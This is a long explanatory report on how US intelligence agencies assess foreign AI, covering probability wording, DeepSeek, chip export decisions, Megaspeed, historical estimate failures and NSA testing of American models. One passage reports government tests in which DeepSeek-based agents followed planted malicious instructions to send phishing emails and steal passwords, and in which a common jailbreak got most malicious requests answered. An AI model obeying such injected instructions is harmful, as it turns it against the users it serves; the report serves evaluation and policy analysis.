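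Likelihood describes how probable an event is, while confidence describes how well evidence and reasoning support that estimate. Someone who has tossed a fair coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50 percent, while someone who has never seen the coin might give the same figure with low confidence. The directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could easily mistake "high confidence" for "very likely".

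An analyst following the rules might write that the foreign laboratory has probably matched the best American model at hacking. A separate sentence would say that confidence is low, because the judgement depends on one engineer and a test that the laboratory could have prepared for. Stating the confidence level would help the president decide whether to wait, since another week of collection could change a low-confidence estimate a great deal but would probably add little to a high-confidence one.

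The directive also tells analysts to identify the assumptions an argument depends on, consider other explanations and say what new evidence would change their minds. They are not supposed to avoid a difficult judgement for fear of being wrong.

Analysts don't always use the table. A writer in The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of assessments says that only a tiny percentage used the framework. He finds it cumbersome and argues that the best work is often an email or a phone call. That may be true for an expert who talks to the same analyst every week, but a president needs the table more if he hears "likely" once from a briefer he barely knows.

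### When a 28 percent chance is enough

In an example with invented numbers, analysts think there is a 10 percent chance that the foreign laboratory has matched the best American model. A source inside the laboratory then warns that it has. From experience, the analysts believe such a source gives a warning in 70 percent of cases where the claim is true and 20 percent of cases where it is false.

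Imagine 100 cases like this one. The laboratory has succeeded in 10 of them, and the source gives a warning in 7. It has not succeeded in the other 90, but the source gives a false warning in 18. Of the 25 warnings, 7 are correct, which is 28 percent. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, gives the same result:

P(true | warning) = (0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.07 ÷ 0.25 = 0.28

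In the directive's terms, the warning has moved the judgement only from "very unlikely" to "unlikely". Many people would guess a probability close to 70 percent, because they forget how rare success was to begin with. A second warning of the same quality would raise the probability to about 58 percent, or "likely", but only if the sources were independent. If both sources had heard the same rumour, the second warning would add almost nothing.

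The president may still be right to act at a 28 percent probability. Suppose he can take some government networks offline now for urgent repairs. If the laboratory has the model, waiting would lead to attacks that cost $50 billion. If it doesn't, the repairs would waste $10 billion. Before the warning, the expected cost is 0.10 × 50 = $5 billion for waiting and 0.90 × 10 = $9 billion for acting, so he should wait. After the warning, it is 0.28 × 50 = $14 billion for waiting and 0.72 × 10 = $7.2 billion for acting, so he should act even though the laboratory probably doesn't have the model.

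With these costs, acting is the better choice when the probability is above 10 ÷ (10 + 50), or about 17 percent. If the two costs were equal, the threshold would be 50 percent. The calculation assumes that the repairs would prevent the attacks and that the president can't cheaply learn more first.

Analysts should supply the 28 percent estimate, and the president should judge the costs. If an official who opposed the repairs persuaded the analysts to write 15 percent, the president would wait. The wording would change only from "unlikely" to "very unlikely", which few readers would notice.

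### Why AI is hard to assess

Analysts can follow a missile programme partly by counting launchers and watching tests, but a trained AI model is a set of files, and they can't judge how capable it is from a photograph of the building that houses it.

Chips and electricity are easier to measure than capability, so analysts use computing power as a proxy for it. If satellite images show a data centre with enough power for 70,000 advanced chips, analysts may still not know whether a training run used 20 or 50 percent of the chips' theoretical speed, or whether it lasted 30 days or 120. Those two unknowns make the highest estimate of the computation ten times the lowest (2.5 × 4). The chips might not have been training a model, since the same hardware can also run finished models for customers. Even with an exact figure for the computation, analysts could misjudge capability, because a laboratory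 can get more from the same amount of computing by using better methods or training on another model's answers.

Much of the useful evidence is public, including research papers, test scores and downloadable weights. Private companies hold other evidence. An American developer may see thousands of linked accounts sending its model suspicious questions, and a cloud provider knows who rents its chips. The law limits what intelligence agencies can collect about Americans and American companies, so the agencies depend partly on what the companies choose to share. They also need the companies' help to compare foreign models with American ones, because a developer's best model may not be public.

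Few people can judge all this evidence well. Those who can test a frontier model thoroughly could earn far more at a company that builds one, and getting a clearance can take many months. The agencies have also lost many experienced staff, according to Intelligence Online's *‘Refuse illegal orders'* (2025).

### Orders to watch foreign AI

In his October 2024 memorandum on AI, Biden gave ODNI and the National Security Council staff 90 days to review the government's intelligence priorities, so that agencies would get better at spotting foreign spying on American AI and chip companies. He gave ODNI 180 days to identify the points in the AI supply chain that foreign actors could most plausibly disrupt. These public tasks were more about protecting American AI than assessing foreign AI, though the memorandum's classified annex dealt with adversaries' use of the technology.

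Both deadlines fell after Biden left office, one just two days after. Trump replaced the memorandum with NSPM-11 in June 2026, so it is no longer binding.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 more directly recommends that the agencies "prioritize, collect, and distribute" intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that could affect national security, working with the Energy Department, CAISI and the White House. It also recommends regularly comparing how far American, rival and adversary security services have adopted AI. The plan is still administration policy, but it sets no deadlines for this work. Most of the results would be classified, so the public can't easily tell how much the agencies have done.

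### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump has also given his intelligence chief a direct role in making AI policy. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force, led by DNI Jay Clayton, held its first official meeting on 15 October 2026 and adopted its charter. Counted from that day, its 120 days end on 12 February 2027.

Clayton has three vice chairs, each with a committee, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Emil Michael of the Pentagon leads the committee on reporting and response, whose work includes designing a system for laboratories to warn the government about hacks and jailbreaks. Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, leads the one on critical infrastructure, and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson leads the one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and National Cyber Director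 Sean Cairncross lead the work on the White House Accord. Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also belong to the task force (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

The White House has released little detail about the charter, but several news organisations have described it. N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian report relaying Politico's account, lists the NSA among the members and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice as an adviser. It reports that Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, can extend the force or hand its work to another agency.

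The force must report on cybersecurity, threats to civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the effects of excessive regulation. It will look at sectors from banking to farming, and at biosecurity and the water supply. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter also proposes examining whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Only Congress could impose a general requirement of that kind, though a president might be able to impose a narrower one under the Defense Production Act. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* notes that the force is also supposed to recommend ways to improve the federal response under existing authorities.

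At its first meeting, the force commissioned the president's council of science advisers to study AI risks. The study covers cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models, and Clayton said that David Sacks would lead it. Directive 203 governs the intelligence community's own analysis, so its rules on probability and dissent would not automatically apply to the study or to the force's final report.

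The task force can't fine or prosecute anyone. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing. In a memorandum dated 13 October, the Justice Department set up its own task force to coordinate AI cases and act as its main contact with Clayton's group, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

### An intelligence chief who makes policy

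American intelligence officers have long held that they should inform decisions without arguing for a particular choice. Under federal law, national intelligence should be objective and independent of political considerations, and Directive 203 forbids analysts to let a preferred policy influence their judgements. Clayton now has to provide objective intelligence about foreign AI while leading what *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) calls broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

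He has already taken positions in his policy role. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and described his task as keeping the US in the lead on AI, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. That risk depends partly on how close foreign laboratories are, which his own analysts have to assess. A finding that the closest rival was two years behind would weaken his case for speed. Without ordering the analysts to change anything, he could delay the assessment, ask a narrower question or leave the item out of the PDB.

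Intelligence chiefs have faced this problem before. William Casey, Ronald Reagan's CIA director, campaigned inside the government for aid to rebels in Nicaragua. George Shultz, the Secretary of State, later testified that he had come to doubt the objectivity of some of the intelligence he received, and he blamed the CIA's involvement in policy.

More recent cases show that analysts can risk their jobs by disagreeing with the president. In March 2025 Trump used a 1798 wartime law to deport alleged members of a Venezuelan gang, claiming that Venezuela's government directed the gang. The National Intelligence Council concluded in April that the government probably did not. An aide to Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, reportedly pressed the council to rewrite its work so that nobody could use it against Gabbard or Trump. In May Gabbard dismissed the council's two leaders, and her office said she was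 removing politics from intelligence.

Intelligence Online later reported that Gabbard had put allies in charge of strategic estimates and suspended the council's long-term forecast. In July 2026, under an acting DNI, the agencies supplied declassified files that Trump presented as evidence of a broken election system, according to SpyTalk's *SpyWeek*. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026), by a former senior CIA officer, argues that analysts are learning from firings and revoked clearances that only silence keeps their jobs safe. All of this happened before Clayton took office, but many of the same analysts now work for him.

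The main arguments for combining the roles are speed and access. Clayton can see classified reports on foreign laboratories, warnings from American developers and the policy options, and take them to the president together. In a crisis lasting hours, a separate policy chief might not know what to ask the agencies for. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed the appointment as a sign that AI would get serious attention but complained that nobody knew what authority the job carried.

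An intelligence chief with strong views can also be right when the analysts are wrong. In August 1962 John McCone, Kennedy's CIA director and one of his policy advisers, suspected that the Soviet Union was preparing to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. In a formal estimate in September, analysts judged this unlikely. McCone kept pressing for more reconnaissance, and in October a spy plane photographed the missile sites.

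McCone's example supports giving an intelligence chief access to the president, but he helped by demanding more evidence, not by changing the estimate. Clayton could also demand more evidence without running AI policy. The agencies have a stake in his new role too. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*, citing the Washington Post, reports that they had sought a bigger part in evaluating advanced models. An assessment that made foreign AI look more dangerous would strengthen their case for that bigger part.

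The existing safeguard is weak in this situation. An analyst who thinks someone has distorted an assessment can complain to ODNI's ombuds, who must work independently and confidentially but reports to one of Clayton's deputies and advises Clayton on objectivity. Congress is better placed to check for distortion because its intelligence committees can ask for successive assessments of foreign AI and compare them. Directive 203 requires analysts to explain how a major judgement differs from earlier ones, so if a judgement shifts after White House policy changes, analysts should at least give reasons.

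## From assessments of Chinese AI to decisions on chips and models

The agencies that Clayton now leads publish very little about Chinese AI. Their Annual Threat Assessment of March 2025 judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030, and that its army probably planned to use language models to create fake news, impersonate people and support attacks on networks. The next edition (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) called China "the most capable competitor" in AI and repeated the 2030 goal, but its AI chapter no longer attributed particular military uses to China's army. The agencies did not estimate in either edition how far Chinese models were behind American ones.

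Other officials have been less cautious. In September 2025 Lutnick said that "American AI dominates", with the Chinese developer DeepSeek "trailing far behind". Three months later, according to DefenseScoop (2025), the Pentagon told Congress that Chinese developers had narrowed the gap during 2024. The two statements cover different periods, so both could be true.

Showing that an assessment changed a decision requires evidence that it came first, that officials relied on it, and that they would probably have decided differently without it. The public record rarely contains evidence of all three.

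### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, Biden's Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and many of the machines that make them. The department said China was using advanced computing to design weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens.

Some public evidence supported the military claim. In June 2022, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had published a study of Chinese military purchasing records. They could identify 97 AI chips, and American companies had designed nearly all of them. This showed that the Chinese military bought American chips, but the study found far fewer than the thousands that a frontier training run needed even then.

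Three weeks before the controls, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the US had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". To stay two generations ahead, a government needs regular estimates of its rival's progress so that it knows what it can safely sell, but it can pursue the largest possible lead without them. Intelligence on military uses probably helped to justify the controls, but the new strategy explains their breadth better than any particular finding about Chinese models.

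The rule applied to chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded with the H800, which computed almost as well as its best chip but had slower connections. Commerce extended the rule to cover the H800 in October 2023. By then DeepSeek had H800s, and it later reported using 2,048 of them to train its V3 model.

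### DeepSeek

DeepSeek drew Washington's attention in January 2025 with R1, a cheap model that came close to OpenAI's best on many tests. The most serious official claims about the company came that June, when a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence services. The official said DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in Chinese military procurement records, had tried to obtain restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia, and had large numbers of Nvidia's banned H100 chips. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

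The official spoke anonymously and published no evidence. The procurement records are also ambiguous, because anyone can download DeepSeek's weights. A contractor can build software on R1 for an army unit without DeepSeek's help, so 150 mentions would show that the military wants the model, but not that DeepSeek willingly provided it.

The government has published much better evidence on what the models can do. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, officials describe testing three DeepSeek models against four American ones on 19 benchmarks in 2025. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The testers also found large differences in security:

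- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.
- When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.
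- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

These are good reasons for a bank not to build an agent on DeepSeek. But a lead of that size on coding and hacking tasks doesn't obviously mean that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind", as Lutnick put it in the same announcement. None of the tests concerned the company's ties to the army.

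Federal restrictions on DeepSeek were fairly limited. In early 2025, several federal bodies, including the Navy and the Commerce Department, told staff not to use DeepSeek on government devices. CAISI had not yet tested the models, so its findings can't have caused those bans. Officials were mainly worried that DeepSeek stores its users' data in China. In December 2025, Congress went further and ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems.

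If officials believed the claims about military support and smuggled chips, they could also have put DeepSeek on the Entity List, Commerce's trade blacklist. Companies on the list need a licence to receive American technology, and Commerce usually refuses it. In March 2025 Commerce added 80 organisations, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which it accused of developing AI models for military use. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* points out that DeepSeek was not among them. More than a year later the government was still holding off on adding DeepSeek, according to a Reuters report relayed in The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

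Officials may have found the evidence weaker than the anonymous official suggested. Trade diplomacy could also explain much of the delay. Commerce added nobody to the list between 9 October 2025 and 23 November 2026. Three weeks into that period, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed a trade truce in Busan, South Korea. But the truce came too late to explain why DeepSeek stayed off the list during the summer of 2025.

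### Copying models through their answers

American officials and companies also accuse Chinese developers of using distillation to copy American models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had done this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 8 September the FBI, the NSA and CISA jointly said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation.

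An American developer is well placed to show that someone is collecting its model's answers, because it can see suspicious accounts in its own records, but it will find it much harder to show how much those answers improved a rival's model. If the average answer in Anthropic's case ran to 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the 16 million exchanges would contain 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. The copied text could still matter a lot, because developers often use small sets of excellent examples late in training to teach a model to reason or write code.

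CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a software flaw into a working attack. CAISI gave it a score of 32 percent, the best so far for an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) but still far behind the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference. That would make sense, because American developers block most requests for attack code, so a developer training on their models' answers would collect few examples. But Moonshot may simply have put less effort into training its model to hack.

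The September statement imposed no penalty, and much of the practical response has come from the companies. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October. American developers also hide more of their models' reasoning, which is some of the most useful material for anyone trying to copy a model.

### How large is the gap?

CAISI's most careful estimate concerns DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the American frontier, using a method from school testing. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model's chance of success is

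P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

The testers then choose the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, and convert the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 has odds of roughly 13 to 1, or about a 93 percent chance, of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving. The eight-month figure comes from matching DeepSeek V4 to an older American model of similar ability, GPT-5.

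V4 looked only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some non-public ones that DeepSeek could not have trained on. The gap also varied greatly by subject. V4 scored 97 percent on one mathematics test, compared with 100 percent for GPT-5.5, but 32 percent on a set of hacking problems where GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent. The overall average is therefore of little use to an official concerned about cyberattacks.

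CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American AI, so outside measurements of the gap are useful. In mid-2026, UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single index, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Epoch later found a gap of six to seven months between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. It also suggests that new chip rules and defences against distillation could widen the gap to nine months.

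| Who measured it | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | V4 Pro and leading American models, on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro and the American frontier, on nine tests chosen in advance | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | The best open-weight models and closed frontier models | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, on a general index | 6–7 months |

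The independent measures agree fairly well, except on the trend. CAISI's chart showed the US pulling away, whereas The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that an index by the company Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant gap. Part of the disagreement may come from whether the gap is measured in points or in months. If American models gained 10 points a month, an eight-month lag would equal 80 points. If they sped up to 20 points a month, the same lag would equal 160, so China could fall further behind in ability while remaining eight months behind.

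These figures also cover only models that outsiders can use. A laboratory in either country may have a better model that it hasn't released, and finding that out is a job for intelligence agencies.

### The decision to sell H200 chips

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's best, but it has roughly six times the performance of the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed for China. Each H200 had to pass through the US for inspection, and the government would take 25 percent of each sale. In January the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse export licences for these sales and began reviewing applications case by case.

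According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials wanted to slow China's efforts to replace American chips while still denying it the newest ones. Bloomberg reported that the White House had concluded that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, already sold systems of comparable performance and could make a few million chips in 2026. If so, refusing to sell the H200 would achieve little. But in June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year.

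Huawei may have expanded quickly, but other evidence casts doubt on the higher number. In a leaked transcript from May 2026, DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors that Huawei could make about 750,000 chips that year for all of China's AI companies, and that he had asked for 200,000 and received 16,000. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

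The Justice Department seemed to view the chips differently. On the day Trump announced the sales, the department disclosed a case against a network accused of smuggling H100s and H200s to China. A federal prosecutor called the chips "the building blocks of AI superiority" and integral to modern military uses.

The assessment of Huawei came before the decision and supported it, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was close to Trump, had also spent months lobbying for the decision. The public can't tell whether the assessment persuaded Trump or he used it to justify what he already wanted to do.

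In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish the licensing records. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that Nvidia and the chipmaker AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese buyers, and that Commerce had approved 879,868 of them by May. That is about a quarter of the request, and enough for 87 clusters of 10,000 chips. Such a cluster is comparable to those that trained GPT-4-generation models, although American laboratories now use more than 100,000 chips at once.

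| Buyer | Chips approved | When the Pentagon listed it as a Chinese military company |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | January 2025, before the approval |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | June 2026, after the approval |
| Baidu | 43,000 | June 2026, after the approval |
| BYD | 4,000 | June 2026, after the approval |

The approvals for Tencent are the hardest to defend, because the Pentagon had already linked it to the Chinese military. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that the Pentagon had also listed the other three in February 2026 but soon withdrew that version of the list. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council under Biden, doubted that Commerce had carried out "any serious national security review", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI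 chips to Chinese firms*. Commerce replied that its January rule imposed significant extra security requirements on applicants, according to Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*.

Very few of the chips seem to have arrived. None had shipped by May, and by August ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 in mainland China. Beijing was approving each purchase and keeping most of the companies' allowances outside the mainland. Nvidia has since stopped shipments. If officials expected the sales to keep China dependent on American chips, they may have misjudged how much dependence Beijing would accept.

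The administration later tightened its controls. Besides restricting rented chips, the November 2026 rules require a licence when a Chinese company has a foreign factory make advanced chips to its design. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia's newer chips, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed its releases for lack of computing power.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset, according to Lau and colleagues. China called the accusation groundless. NPR said it could not independently verify the claims, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice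 Department had not confirmed them. His statement doesn't necessarily contradict the reported finding, because an intelligence agency can reach a conclusion on evidence that a prosecutor could not use in court.

The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 into whether Megaspeed was diverting AI chips to China. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal list of companies it would not sell to, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed.

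According to the Times, Commerce agents investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, but a Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Republican Senator Tom Cotton had asked Lutnick in October 2025 to investigate the company. According to Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had supported blacklisting Megaspeed "for months", but that Commerce "has the pen".

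Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies, including a unit of Alibaba, to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba denies ever diverting restricted chips.

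The listing came 25 days after the Times report, following more than two years of suspicion. Between the report and the listing, Bessent and several senators complained in public, and Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill to force a decision within 30 days. The press and Congress therefore look like the immediate cause. The criminal inquiry could be a more innocent reason for the delay, since investigators sometimes avoid alerting a suspect, but agents had already visited Megaspeed's premises by June 2025. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced him.

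McGuire argued that the listing would achieve little because it lacks the label Commerce normally adds to extend a ban to foreign-made goods, and factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips. BIS replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS seems to be right. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that a separate rule already covers advanced chips worldwide.

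On the same day, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, who had resigned eleven days earlier. Trump had lobbied for his return, and senior officials had assured the company that it posed no risk to national security.

### The missile gap and the Iraq estimate

The White House's reported estimate of Huawei's production resembles a mistake American analysts made about Soviet missiles. After the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile and launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the analysts had to judge how fast it would build more missiles. They had few photographs, so they worked partly from what Soviet industry could produce. In August 1958 they estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. The Air Force wanted more missiles of its own, and its intelligence staff tended to give the highest estimates.

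In September 1961, using new satellite photographs, analysts cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Historians put the real number at about four. President Dwight Eisenhower had doubted the missile gap, partly because of secret U-2 spy plane photographs that he could not show the public. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and sped up American missile programmes soon after taking office. The programmes continued after the new estimate, and the US eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

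Estimates of Chinese AI could fail in the same way if analysts assume that a factory's capacity equals its output of finished chips, or that a data centre with enough power will produce a frontier model. Exaggerated estimates of a rival's strength can support opposite policies. In the 1960s they were a reason to build more missiles, and in 2025 Huawei's strength was a reason to sell China more American chips.

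The October 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq was wrong mainly because its sources were poor. It stated that Iraq had biological weapons, relying heavily on an Iraqi engineer in Germany known as Curveball, who claimed to have worked on mobile laboratories. German intelligence passed on his reports but would not let American officers question him, and in 2011 he admitted that he had made the story up. Most agencies also thought that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium, although the Energy Department's specialists believed they were for rockets. Analysts knew that Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before 1991, so they took a lack of evidence as a sign of concealment.

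Officials removed many caveats and dissents from the public version of the estimate, so its conclusions appeared more certain than those in the secret version. The White House was already preparing for a possible war when senators requested the estimate, so the document probably influenced Congress more than the president. Caution is also sensible when an unnamed official describes DeepSeek's military ties, since the public gets the conclusion without the analysts' doubts.

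### A warning that helped

In autumn 2021 US agencies concluded from satellite images of troops and equipment, and from secret intelligence about Russian plans, that Russia was preparing a large invasion of Ukraine. Biden sent his CIA director, William Burns, to Moscow in November to warn the Russian government that the US knew. American officials shared intelligence with allies and made parts of it public, including a suspected Russian plan to stage a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext.

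Russia invaded anyway on 24 February 2022. But the warning had given Western governments several months to prepare sanctions and send weapons, and it made Russia's pretexts harder to believe. Intelligence fairly clearly shaped decisions in this case, because Burns's trip and the disclosures make little sense without it. The agencies were less successful at predicting how the war would go, and many officials expected Kyiv to fall within days.

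Commercial satellites let outsiders check the claim about troops. Officials could make some claims about AI checkable too by publishing tests of models that anyone can download, as CAISI does. They can't easily do this for claims about a secret model or claims based on a spy's report on a chip factory.

### What stays secret

Mast's records show how many chips Commerce approved, but not the advice behind the approvals. The Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department normally review such applications, and outsiders don't know whether any of them objected. Outsiders also don't know how the agencies estimated Huawei's production, whether analysts dissented, or whether Trump read any of it before he announced the sales.

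The classified file on DeepSeek might contain intercepted messages that prove military cooperation, or little more than the procurement records. In the Megaspeed case, the public doesn't know the confidence level of the reported finding about the former executive or how many sources support it. The intelligence committees can ask to see such material, and Democrats have promised to investigate the chip sales when they take control of Congress in January 2027. Under the current classification order, most secret records become public automatically only after 25 years, so an assessment written for the H200 decision in December 2025 would normally stay closed until the end of 2050.

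## Classified government testing of American models

Intelligence agencies now assess American AI models as well as foreign ones. The NSA leads this work and publishes almost nothing about it. In autumn 2026 it reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research that had found weaknesses in encryption, although no statute clearly lets it order an American company to stop mathematical research.

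### How the NSA came to test domestic models

The NSA protects the government's most sensitive networks, so it has to know what an attacker could do with the best available AI models, most of which are American. The agency opened an AI Security Center in September 2023. In his October 2024 memorandum on AI, Biden gave it 120 days to develop quick classified tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks. He gave the Energy Department similar work on nuclear and radiological weapons, where the test questions themselves can reveal secrets. But he made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, the companies' main contact for voluntary testing.

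Trump reversed that ranking in Executive Order 14409, which lets the NSA's director decide which models count as covered frontier models. Officials had debated for months how large the agency's role should be, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

The limits on collecting intelligence about Americans don't prevent these tests, because a developer that hands over a model has agreed to them. The NSA doesn't always need that agreement. When Trump signed the order, Breaking Defense (2026) noted that most of the system was voluntary but that there was "no opting-out of the NSA oversight". That is true of released models, which the NSA can use like any other customer and score on its benchmark, but it needs the developer's help to test an unreleased one.

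### What developers hand over

The government has not published the framework for these tests, but some of its terms have leaked. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saw a draft and sent joint comments, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The White House accepted their request that the framework not interfere with A/B testing, in which a developer compares versions of a model. The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, which is odd because a warning before release is most valuable when the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards.

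In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models." He did not say whether any developer had supplied an unreleased one. Defense One points out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or receiving it to test the security of classified networks. The company might see the NSA's classified test questions if the model stays on its servers, but giving the NSA a copy creates a second place where thieves could steal the weights.

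As of August, the White House had not said which models would qualify, and no designation appears to have become public since. Some powerful models may never reach the testers, because the order's 30-day access period is tied to a planned release to trusted partners. A company could keep a model for its own researchers without triggering that period. The America First Policy Institute proposes requiring disclosure of any system above the threshold, whatever its stage of development.

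CAISI still tests models and publishes some of the results, including those for DeepSeek's models. The NSA can add its knowledge of secret attack methods, which it could not share with testers without clearance. In August the White House was still settling the exact roles of CISA and NIST, CAISI's parent body.

The NSA also wants the models for its own operations. The New York Times reported that the agency was experimenting with versions of Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to judge how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 during the export ban in June. The NSA therefore has a stake in the models it judges, and it might want to use an ability itself while keeping it from everyone else.

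### What was found weak in 2026

Much of the internet's security depends on public-key cryptography, which uses calculations that are easy in one direction and very hard in the other. A computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but if the product has more than 600 digits, no existing computer can recover the primes in a useful amount of time with known methods. A large quantum computer could, so NIST has approved "post-quantum" methods that rely on different mathematical problems. Trump's June 2026 order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, had already required federal agencies to move to these methods.

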